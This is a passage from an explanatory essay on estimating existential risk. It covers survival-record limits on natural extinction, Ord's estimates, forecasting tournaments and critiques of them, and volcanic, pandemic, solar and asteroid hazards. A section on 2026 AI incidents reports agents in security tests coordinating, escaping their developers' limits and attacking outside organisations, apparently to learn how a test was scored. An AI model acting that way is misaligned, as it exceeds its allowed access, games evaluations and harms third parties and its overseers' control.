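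In this model, science has the same chance of arising every year. As that chance approaches zero, the likelihood of the record changes from e^(−μt) to (1 + μt)e^(−μt). This raises the likely limit from 0.12 to 0.19 percent per century and the near-certain limit from about 0.7 to 0.8 percent. The correction is less than a factor of two however slowly science tends to develop.

The reply fails if science always takes the same amount of time to develop. Then any species with scientists must have survived that long, however high the risk was, and only the years afterwards count as evidence. If science takes 195,000 years to develop, we have 5,000 years of useful record, and the likely upper limit on the risk rises to about 4.5 percent per century.

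Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find it implausible that science develops on a fixed timetable. Anyone who accepts both that timetable and an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year has to believe that humanity survived against odds of hundreds of millions to one, but that science could never have developed early by an equally rare stroke of luck. The researchers also tested a model in which science requires many steps in sequence. The model needed 16 steps to make a risk at the near-certain limit compatible with a typical survival record of about 200,000 years. With that many steps, science had less than a 0.02 percent chance of arriving within the first 100,000 years.

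They also cite archaeological evidence suggesting that human development could have gone faster. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. But people who could make art were still far from being able to date fossils. Farming also began independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the last ice age, which suggests that the timing of human development may have had limited room to vary.

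Evidence from other species avoids most of this problem, since their survival has little to do with whether humans are around to study them. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 0.02 percent per century. Species in the human family typically lasted about 970,000 years, after correcting for gaps in the fossil record, which implies an extinction rate of about 0.01 percent per century. Mass extinctions have occurred 18 times in 541 million years, or about once every 30 million years. All of these rates are well below the upper limits on our own species' extinction rate estimated from its 200,000-year record.

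### What the limit leaves out

The calculation puts an upper limit only on the risk of extinction. A disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people but left survivors would not interrupt humanity's record of survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite one estimate that very large eruptions happen about every 17,000 years, which would mean roughly a dozen since our species appeared. We can infer that such eruptions rarely if ever kill everyone, but not how many people the next one would kill.

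The record also provides little evidence about the risk of permanent collapse, because for most of it there was no civilisation. Farming is about 10,000 years old. Applying the same formula to that period gives a likely upper limit of 2.3 percent per century on the risk of a natural disaster that ends farming worldwide, twenty times the limit for extinction.

The argument also assumes that natural risks have stayed constant or fallen. Some may have risen. Air travel can carry a new disease around the world in days, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Solar storms were harmless to people without power grids. The survival record therefore gives little reassurance about natural events whose damage depends on modern technology.

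The limit still gives a starting point for judging how much worse a natural risk has become. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks natural disease now has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year must also think that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous, or 870 times using the limit based on the whole genus. They add that if human activity pushes a natural risk to more than twice their limit, most of that risk comes from human circumstances. A critic could accept the arithmetic and still want governments to prepare for the disease, because it would be just as deadly whatever share of the risk came from human activity.

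### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave his best guess of the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. Existential catastrophes include extinction but are not limited to it.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| All natural risks except pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
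| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) | 1 in 10 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord does not count natural pandemics as a natural risk, because society and technology have greatly changed how diseases arise and spread. Even if we add them to the natural total, the human-made total is still more than 800 times as large. AI accounts for over half of the total risk in the table.

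He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if every human-made estimate were three times too high and every natural one three times too low, human-made risk would still be about 90 times as large as natural risk. Critics doubt that a factor of three is a wide enough margin of error.

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA (2020) admired Ord's book but found its margin of error, a factor of three, surprisingly precise. He thought that even after years of research, estimates of existential risk might still be wrong by several factors of ten. He was also unsure whether the AI figure covers only systems that seize power against their makers' wishes or also those that faithfully serve a tyrant. He was surprised that Ord rated the risk from "other environmental damage", such as the loss of species or resources, at ten times that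 from natural pandemics. He had no firm argument against that estimate and mostly dismissed his own intuition, because he found humanity's survival record persuasive.

Ord's two catch-all categories, "other" and "unforeseen" human-made risks, deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Together they come to about 5 percent, roughly 50 times his figure for nuclear war. Leaving room for dangers nobody has thought of is reasonable, since few people in 1920 could have foreseen nuclear weapons. But no evidence could show whether their probability is 1 in 30 or 1 in 3,000.

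In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said he thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because the world was no longer heading for the worst emissions scenario. Scientists had also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The last major nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to lapse in 2026, and the foundation that had supplied about 45 percent of the money for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn.

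Ord saw no clear direction in the risks from pandemics and AI. Scientists had developed covid vaccines in a year, when the previous record was ten, but laboratories were still making pathogens more dangerous to study them. AI systems had learned a great deal about human values from books and websites, and governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the world's largest companies were now racing each other. Ord gave no new estimates because he had rounded most of his earlier ones to the nearest factor of ten and thought none had changed by that much.

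### Why new technologies have no comparable record

Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Applying the survival formula to that period gives a likely upper limit of 94 percent per century on the risk that they cause human extinction, so our survival so far rules out almost no level of risk. For AI more capable than any that exists today, we have no survival record to use.

People have to build estimates of human-made risks from assumptions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do this for the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. They suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone by blocking out sunlight and causing a "nuclear winter". The risk of extinction that year would then have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their near-certain upper limit on the annual risk from natural causes.

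The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction. If only one in a million would, the risk in 1962 falls to about 1 in 3 million, below every limit on natural risk in the earlier table. Ord said in his 2024 talk that scientists knew of no way for an all-out war with the arsenals of the time to cause extinction.

Human extinction is hard to cause by any means. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Remote communities might well outlast a war. Longtermists worry more about engineered pathogens and AI partly because someone could design a pathogen to reach isolated groups, and a hostile AI could look for survivors.

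Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but acknowledge that estimating the human-made risks is far more speculative. Given their limit on natural risk, anyone who thinks AI has more than about a 0.12 percent chance of causing extinction this century should rank it above all natural causes of extinction combined. That threshold is far below Ord's 10 percent, so a person can think his figure is wildly exaggerated and still agree with his ranking.

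### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether careful argument could bring such estimates closer together. It recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. They worked in teams through four stages, explaining their forecasts and trying to persuade each other. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, the organisers also rewarded persuasive explanations and accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast.

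The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined. The organisers also published figures for particular dangers. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period.

| Event by 2100 | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
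| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at about a twenty-sixth of Ord's estimate, although his covers more kinds of catastrophe and a longer period. Like Ord, they ranked AI first, but they reversed part of his ranking by judging nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. They put the risk of natural extinction, excluding natural diseases, at roughly a tenth of the risk from nuclear war and about a hundredth of the risk from AI. Their figure for AI is nearly four times the 0.1 percent that Greaves and MacAskill assume in their case for spending on AI safety.

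Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them to persuade each other. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

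The choice of participants may explain part of the gap. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Around half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in arguments about the end of the world.

The wording of the questions may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more experience with probabilities, but the tournament did not test this. Even a tenfold effect could change the conclusion, because it would lower the superforecasters' AI estimate to 0.038 percent, below the likely limit for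 natural extinction.

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. On four tests, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given it 24.6 percent. In July 2025, for instance, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely and experts 8.6 percent.

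That doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, since a person can be right that AI will improve quickly and still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in green technology. The institute also found no significant connection between people's accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

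If humanity is still here in 2100, that will be only very slight evidence for the superforecasters' estimate over the experts', because the superforecasters gave survival a 99 percent chance and the experts gave it 94 percent.

### Should such figures guide policy?

*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts estimated the chance of human extinction within five years. Their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

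A forecaster can base a probability on similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents. But nothing in the past resembles the creation of a superintelligent AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think neither the extinction of animals nor the industrial revolution is close enough to help. A forecaster can also use a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones, while physicists can estimate how much dust a collision would throw up. Nobody has such a theory of how AI companies and governments will behave.

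That leaves personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that even a good track record cannot reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1 percent. That forecaster would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Yet on a standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to establish reliably that the other forecaster is better.

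They also suspect that the errors tend to overstate the risk, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They think an unexplained guess is not good enough, since governments have to justify costly restrictions to citizens who disagree. They prefer policies that would be useful whether the risk is high or negligible.

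*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) makes a related criticism, based on a statistical problem called the optimizer's curse. Suppose five threats each have a true risk of 1 in 10,000, and each estimate is equally likely to be 100 times too high or 100 times too low. In 31 cases out of 32, at least one threat will appear to have a risk of 1 in 100 and top the list. A well-measured risk, such as an asteroid impact, cannot rise this way. In titotal's simulation, the top threat's estimate was typically more than 50,000 times too high.

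That figure depends heavily on how large the random errors are, and titotal says the article is not rigorous science. Careful forecasters may also have already lowered their estimates to allow for such errors. Still, the criticism fits Ord's table well, since Ord himself writes that the largest risks are among the least understood.

Defenders of these estimates answer that uncertainty can also be a reason for concern. If someone thinks the risk from AI is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, their overall estimate should be about 1 in 200, because the average depends almost entirely on the higher figure. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar point, asking how they could be confident that restricting AI development would be unnecessary and would probably make things worse if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader also asked whether a policy that should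 be useful when the risk is negligible should also be useful when the risk is high.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, because others can check who has predicted AI progress well. Probabilities can also complement other tools, such as planning for several scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI progress, but they object to forecasts of extinction, which cannot be checked.

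They are right that a government should not treat 10 percent, or 0.38 percent, as a measurement, but it must still decide what to fund. A finance minister who spends nothing on AI safety is acting as if the risk were very small or nothing could reduce it, and has no better evidence for that than Ord has for 1 in 10. It would also be a mistake to put asteroids ahead of AI merely because scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids, since they have found that risk to be small and the risk from AI is unknown.

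### The AI incidents of 2026

In his 2024 talk, Ord noted that the leading AI systems produced text and were not inherently agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by taking actions. By 2026, companies widely used such systems as agents, and some had done serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in security tests had broken into outside organisations' computers. METR, which tests AI systems, investigated the OpenAI case and reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to control the pace of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

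In these incidents, agents coordinated with each other, escaped their developers' limits and attacked targets nobody had given them. People who already feared a catastrophe see this as a warning, because a loss of control over more capable systems might begin the same way. When Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in 2026, they wrote that estimates of extinction risk were no more rigorous than two years earlier. They also think that concentrating on extinction and superintelligence hinders a broader approach to AI safety.

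The incidents make it harder to call AI a remote danger, since agents have already caused harm that their developers did not intend. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because breaking into a company's computers is very far from killing everyone. Forecasters still have only their own judgement to estimate how likely AI is to progress from such break-ins to causing extinction.

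## How likely and how severe natural disasters are

Eruptions, epidemics, solar storms and asteroid impacts have all happened many times, so scientists can estimate their frequency by counting them. The chance that one of these disasters causes human extinction is the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Geology, medical history and astronomy provide fair estimates of the first number. Estimates of the second depend on judgement, much as they do for AI, because no such disaster has ever killed everyone.

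### How large eruptions cool the world

Volcanologists measure an eruption's magnitude by the mass of material it ejects, on a scale where each step up means ten times as much. A magnitude 7 eruption ejects at least 100 billion tonnes, and a magnitude 8 eruption, or "super-eruption", at least a trillion.

Ash and hot gas from a volcanic eruption devastate the surrounding region, but sulphur causes the worldwide damage. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *New ice core records rewrite volcanic history*, eruptions release sulphur dioxide, which turns into sulphate aerosols, tiny particles that deflect sunlight away from the Earth's surface. If the sulphur reaches the stratosphere, which is above the weather, rain can't wash the aerosols out, so they stay up for a few years. Summers get colder, frosts come at the wrong time and monsoons can weaken, so harvests may fail thousands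 of miles from the volcano.

The last magnitude 7 eruption was Tambora, in Indonesia, in 1815. In the University of Birmingham's *Risk of volcano catastrophe ‘a roll of the dice’, say experts*, the volcanologist Mike Cassidy says that about 100,000 people died locally and the average global temperature fell by a degree. Crops failed in 1816, the "year without a summer", and famine, violent uprisings and epidemics followed. Other estimates are lower, at around 71,000 local deaths and about half a degree of cooling. Nobody has a reliable count of the deaths elsewhere, partly because Europe had just come out of the Napoleonic Wars and many people would have gone hungry anyway.

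Cassidy thinks a repeat of the 1815 Tambora eruption could be worse, because the world now has eight times as many people and over forty times as much trade. Trade could also help, since countries with good harvests can sell food to countries without them, as long as their governments don't ban exports. People are also much richer than in 1815, which could reduce deaths because famine mostly kills the poor. By Cassidy's figure, Tambora killed about one person in 10,000. The same share of today's population would be around 800,000 people. This is only a rough guide, because the toll would depend heavily on where the volcano is and how governments respond.

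### Where the one-in-six estimate comes from

Geologists can estimate how often super-eruptions happen by counting their deposits in rock. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, used a database of 1,379 eruptions from the last 100,000 years. The database contains fewer eruptions from earlier periods, almost certainly because traces of older ones have disappeared or nobody has found them. The researchers therefore used only the periods for which they judged the record nearly complete, and assumed that eruptions occur at random at a constant average rate. They estimated that a super-eruption happens about once every 17,000 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years. This gives a chance of about 0.6 percent per century, with a range of 0.2 to 1.9 percent.

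The geological record suggests that volcanic eruptions of magnitude 7 or above occur about once every 1,200 years, an 8 percent chance per century. The better-known estimate of one in six per century is based on ice cores.

Snow in Greenland and Antarctica traps volcanic sulphate, and later snow buries it. Lin, Svensson and colleagues (2022), in *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism*, measured sulphate in three ice cores from each region, covering the period from 60,000 to 9,000 years ago. They looked for spikes well above the background level and corrected for the thinning of deep layers, some of which have lost more than 90 percent of their thickness. When a spike in Greenland matched one in Antarctica, they concluded that the eruption had spread sulphur around the world. They found 85 such eruptions and estimated how much each had reduced the energy the Earth absorbs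 from the sun.

By this measure, 69 of the eruptions were stronger than Tambora. The researchers could not match the cores for about 8,000 years of the period, so these 69 fall within roughly 43,000 years, an average of one every 625 years. Dividing 100 by 625 gives 16 percent, the one-in-six chance per century that Lara Mani, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compares to a roll of the dice. If eruptions are random, the chance of at least one in a century is slightly lower, at 15 percent, because some centuries have more than one.

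Mani describes this as the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption, but Lin and colleagues measured the effect on climate, and they note that the amount of material an eruption threw out can't be measured directly from ice cores. Their rate is about five times the geological rate they cite for eruptions of Tambora's size. Deposits missing from the geological record probably explain much of the gap, but a smaller eruption from sulphur-rich magma could also cool the world as much as Tambora did. The one-in-six figure is best understood as the chance of an eruption with at least Tambora's effect on climate, which is also more useful for judging the risk to harvests.

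The figure is uncertain for other reasons too. Lin and colleagues put the error on a single sulphate deposit at 26 to 40 percent, depending on the core, so some eruptions close to Tambora's strength may be wrongly counted as above or below it. They also count six eruptions at least as strong as Tambora in the last 2,500 years, which would imply a chance of about 21 percent per century, although six is a small sample. Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, used sulphur isotopes to confirm that most of the largest sulphate spikes in an Antarctic core came from eruptions that reached the stratosphere, as the method requires.

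Scientists know little about where the next large eruption will be. Mani and Cassidy say researchers have located only a handful of the 97 large eruptions of the last 60,000 years, so dozens of dangerous volcanoes may be unidentified.

### Could a super-eruption cause extinction?

The largest eruption of the last 100,000 years was Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. In the 1990s the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose suggested that it caused a "volcanic winter" that nearly wiped out our species, which would help explain why humans are so genetically similar. Later evidence counts against this idea. In 2018 Eugene Smith and colleagues reported finding microscopic glass from Toba at two sites on the South African coast, where people had lived through the eruption without any sign of decline. Sediments from Lake Malawi show no severe cooling in East Africa.

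Part of the dispute is about how much sulphur Toba released. Estimates collected in *Radiative forcing by super-volcano eruptions* (2024) run from 100 million to 10 billion tonnes of sulphur dioxide, compared with about 56 million for Tambora. The magnitude 7 eruption of Samalas, also in Indonesia, released 144 to 170 million tonnes in 1257, which is more than the lowest estimate for Toba.

Cooling also does not rise in proportion to the sulphur released. With more sulphate in the stratosphere, droplets collide and grow, and larger droplets reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall out sooner. On Lin and colleagues' figures, the Oruanui super-eruption in New Zealand, about 25,000 years ago, reduced the energy the Earth absorbs by only about twice as much as Tambora did. Zachary McGraw and colleagues modelled this effect in 2024 and concluded that cooling is unlikely to exceed 1.5°C however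 much sulphur an eruption releases. But their result depends on how large the droplets become, which nobody has observed in a super-eruption. On their most pessimistic assumption, the world could cool by about 5°C.

Other climate scientists doubt the 1.5°C limit. Tree rings suggest that some much smaller eruptions, such as one around the year 540, cooled northern summers by more than that, although northern summer temperatures aren't a global average. A super-eruption might also release its sulphur in pulses over several years. The droplets would then stay smaller, and farmers would face a run of bad harvests, which is harder to survive on stored food than a single one.

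Volcanologists who want more preparation generally accept that an explosive eruption is very unlikely to kill everyone by itself. They worry more that one could start a famine, a financial crisis and a war over food in a world already facing other problems. No super-eruption has happened since people began farming, and the survival of hunter-gatherers in South Africa through an earlier one is weak evidence about how cities that depend on global trade would cope.

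Ord put the chance that a super-eruption causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 10,000. If Rougier and colleagues are right about how often super-eruptions happen, this implies that about one in 60 would permanently ruin humanity's future. Our survival so far is consistent with that rate, since a species that faced a dozen super-eruptions at those odds would have about an 80 percent chance of surviving them all. But the evidence from Toba gives little reason for a higher estimate. Most of the risk in Ord's figure is presumably that civilization collapses and never recovers.

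### Natural pandemics

A new disease does most of its harm by killing people directly, but it also fills hospitals, keeps workers at home and closes borders. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled a record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 to estimate how often severe ones occur. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments have since cut many epidemics short, and they wanted to know how diseases behave without these interventions.

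They measured each epidemic's intensity, i, as deaths per thousand people in the world per year. The chance that a given epidemic reaches at least intensity i fits the formula

0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001)/0.0113]^(−0.71).

The 1918 influenza killed between 20 and 100 million people. Marani and colleagues use a figure of 32 million, or 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year over three years. Putting 5.7 into the formula gives a chance of about 0.35 percent, or about one in 290, that an epidemic is at least that intense.

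"Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics" estimates yearly risk from the intensity of past epidemics and the number of new ones each year, which has varied ninefold since 1600. Epidemics were frequent around 1918, when one as intense as that year's influenza was likely about once every 91 years. At the rate of 2000 to 2019, the average wait is 400 years (95 percent confidence interval 332 to 489), which means a 22 percent chance per century. According to the paper, new diseases have been emerging from animals more often as people change the environment. If the rate of emergence triples, the average wait falls to 127 years and the chance per century rises to about 55 percent.

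An epidemic that killed the same share of people as the 1918 influenza would cause about 140 million deaths today. A similar virus might well kill fewer people now, because many victims in 1918 died of bacterial pneumonia, which antibiotics can now treat. However, air travel would spread the virus faster.

Covid-19 was much less intense. Marani and colleagues put it at 0.33 deaths per thousand people per year, an intensity they expect about once every 59 years. They used confirmed deaths up to mid-2021, which left out many deaths. The World Health Organization later estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, a rate about three times as high. An epidemic of that intensity would come only about once a century. Marani and colleagues also cite modelling that suggests some countries would have had eight times as many deaths without lockdowns, contact tracing and quarantine. Eight times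 as many deaths worldwide would have made Covid about half as intense as the 1918 influenza. They expect an epidemic of that underlying severity about once every 209 years, which means a 38 percent chance of one in a 100-year lifetime.

Covid showed how much a government's response can change the death toll, and how much disruption a disease can cause even when it kills a small fraction of the people it infects. It is uncertain whether Covid counts as a natural disaster, because scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

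The formula has a fat tail, meaning here that an epidemic ten times as intense as another is only about five times as rare. If the curve continued indefinitely, an epidemic that killed more than half of humanity per year would occur about once every 11,000 years, a nearly 1 percent chance per century. That is nearly a hundred times Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic.

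There is little reason to extend the curve so far, because the data only cover intensities up to roughly that of the 1918 flu and the formula is a guess beyond that. A disease that kills most of its victims quickly often has fewer chances to spread, people's immune systems differ, and survivors isolate themselves. But disease has wiped out other species. The native rats of Christmas Island died out around 1900 after ships brought black rats carrying a parasite, and a fungus has probably driven about 90 amphibian species to extinction. The rats lived on one small island, and many of the amphibians had small ranges and shared the fungus with hardier species that kept it circulating. Humans live almost everywhere and can work out what is killing them. A natural pathogen could conceivably kill every human, but none in four centuries of records has come close.

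### Solar storms

On 1 September 1859 the English astronomer Richard Carrington saw a brilliant flare on the sun. Less than a day later a cloud of magnetised gas reached the Earth. People saw auroras in the Caribbean, telegraph lines failed across Europe and North America, and some operators got electric shocks.

Such a cloud, called a coronal mass ejection, makes the Earth's magnetic field fluctuate, which drives electric currents through long conductors such as the telegraph wires of 1859 and today's power lines. These currents can overheat the large transformers that connect parts of a power grid, and can make the voltage so unstable that the grid shuts down. In March 1989, a storm weaker than the 1859 Carrington storm blacked out Quebec in under two minutes and left six million people without power for about nine hours. Storms can also damage satellites and disrupt navigation signals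 and radio.

Estimates of how often a storm like the Carrington event occurs differ widely. In *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* (2012), the physicist Pete Riley put the chance at about 12 percent per decade. In *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (2017), Riley and Jeffrey Love got 10.3 percent from one statistical curve and 3 percent from another. David Moriña and colleagues used a different model in *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* (2019) and got between 0.46 and 1.88 percent.

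| Estimate | Chance per decade | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Riley (2012) | 12% | 72% |
| Riley and Love (2017), power-law curve | 10.3% | 66% |
| Riley and Love (2017), lognormal curve | 3% | 26% |
| Moriña and colleagues (2019) | 0.46–1.88% | 5–17% |

The century figures depend on the chance being the same in every decade. The estimates vary so much because the standard index of magnetic storms begins in 1957, and no storm since then has been as strong as the Carrington storm probably was. Researchers have to extrapolate from weaker storms, and curves that fit those equally well can give different estimates for the extremes. Even the Carrington storm's strength is uncertain, since few observatories were measuring the magnetic field in 1859. One such storm in 167 years implies a chance of about 6 percent per decade, in the middle of the range, but that is probably too high because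 the 167 years are counted from the storm itself.

The damage from a solar storm as strong as the Carrington event of 1859 is hard to estimate. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, suggested in 2013 that such a storm could leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for between 16 days and two years, mainly because large transformers take so long to replace. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, concluded in 2012 that the voltage would probably collapse before many transformers suffered serious damage. In that case operators might restore power within hours or days. In May 2024 the strongest storm in two decades disrupted satellite-guided tractors in the United States but caused no major blackout. It was much weaker than the Carrington event, so it doesn't show which estimate is right.

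The atmosphere protects people on the ground from the radiation, so nearly all deaths would come from the loss of electricity. Hospitals have backup generators but limited fuel, and cities need power to pump water. An outage of a few days would kill some people, and one lasting many months across a continent could kill a great many. Nobody has described a plausible way for an outage to kill everyone, since billions of people lived without electricity until recently and some still do.

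### Asteroids

Scientists understand asteroids better than any other natural threat because astronomers can find one and calculate where it will be decades from now. NASA's estimates show how much the danger depends on an asteroid's size.

| Width | Number near Earth | Share found | Average time between impacts | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 5 million | 0.4% | 100 years | Explosion in the air, injuries |
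| 140 m | 25,000 | Under half | 20,000 years | Destruction of a city or region |
| 1 km | 900 | 95% | 500,000 years | Worldwide cooling and crop loss |
| 10 km | 4 | Nearly all | 100–200 million years | Mass extinction |

An asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 and injured around 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass. The object that flattened some 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest in 1908 was probably 50 or 60 metres wide. Objects of that size hit the Earth roughly once in a thousand years.

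The average impact rate overstates the present danger from large asteroids, because astronomers know that the ones they have tracked will not hit us in the next century. An asteroid at least a kilometre wide has a 1-in-5,000 chance of striking in a typical century. Astronomers have found 95 percent of these asteroids, so the chance that an undiscovered one strikes this century is about 1 in 100,000. This supports Mani's claim that a giant eruption would affect the climate about as much as a 1-kilometre asteroid and is hundreds of times more likely. Even if only a super-eruption would be as severe as the asteroid, its 0.6 percent chance per century is about 600 times the chance of an undiscovered asteroid striking.

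Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. According to the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, it was between 40 and 90 metres wide and could have severely damaged a local region. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a notice when the chance of an impact exceeds 1 percent. Its final notice on 2024 YR4 reported that the chance peaked at 3.1 percent in February 2025 and fell to 0.004 percent by 24 February (IAWN, 2025).

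When an asteroid is going to miss the Earth, astronomers expect its estimated chance of impact to rise and then suddenly fall. Early observations leave a long strip of places where the asteroid might be on the day it passes. If the strip is 100 Earth-widths long and the Earth is inside it, the chance of a hit is about 1 percent. Better observations might shorten the strip to 33 Earth-widths. If the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3 percent, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. Further observations usually shorten the strip until the Earth is outside it. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) ruled out any significant chance of an impact for the next century.

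Asteroid 2024 YR4 could still hit the Moon, and the chance of an impact rose from 1.7 percent in February 2025 to a peak of 4.3 percent, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026). Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again, but a team found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might be able to see it. The asteroid will miss the Moon, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports. The new observations made its predicted position more than 30 times as precise. According to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, it will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800.

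Even when 2024 YR4 had an estimated 3.1 percent chance of hitting Earth, it posed no risk of human extinction, because it was far too small. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Riskiest Asteroid Ever Is No Longer a Threat*, the planetary scientist Richard Binzel said that objects this size pass harmlessly near the Earth and Moon as often as a few times a year. As telescopes improve, astronomers will probably find more asteroids that look dangerous for a few weeks, and the public could easily mistake the extra discoveries for a growing threat.

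Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million over the next century. Comets are part of the remaining danger because some arrive from the outer solar system with only about a year's warning.

### Probable catastrophes and improbable extinctions

The more often a type of disaster has happened, the more reassuring it is that humanity has survived it. Eruptions with Tambora's effect on climate happen about once every 625 years, so there have been about 320 in the last 200,000 years. If each had even a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, our species would have had only about a 4 percent chance of surviving them all. Such eruptions are frequent enough to be worth preparing for, but their frequency is also good evidence that another one won't cause extinction, unless modern conditions have made them vastly more deadly.

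Critics who call natural disasters more probable than the dangers longtermists worry about are often comparing events of different severity. A pandemic as intense as the 1918 influenza, at 22 percent per century, is more likely than an existential catastrophe from AI, which Ord puts at 1 in 10. But on his figures, AI is a thousand times more likely than a natural pandemic to permanently ruin humanity's future. That gap is smaller if Ord greatly exaggerates the danger from AI, but a high chance of another pandemic like the one in 1918 doesn't reduce it.

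Counting future lives changes which pandemic risk is greater. A 22 percent chance of a pandemic that kills 140 million people amounts to about 31 million expected deaths. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a natural pandemic that kills all 8.2 billion people alive amounts to 820,000, so the survivable pandemic is by far the greater danger to people now living. But if extinction would also prevent 100 trillion future lives, the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, the same 1-in-10,000 chance amounts to an expected loss of 10 billion lives, making extinction the greater danger.

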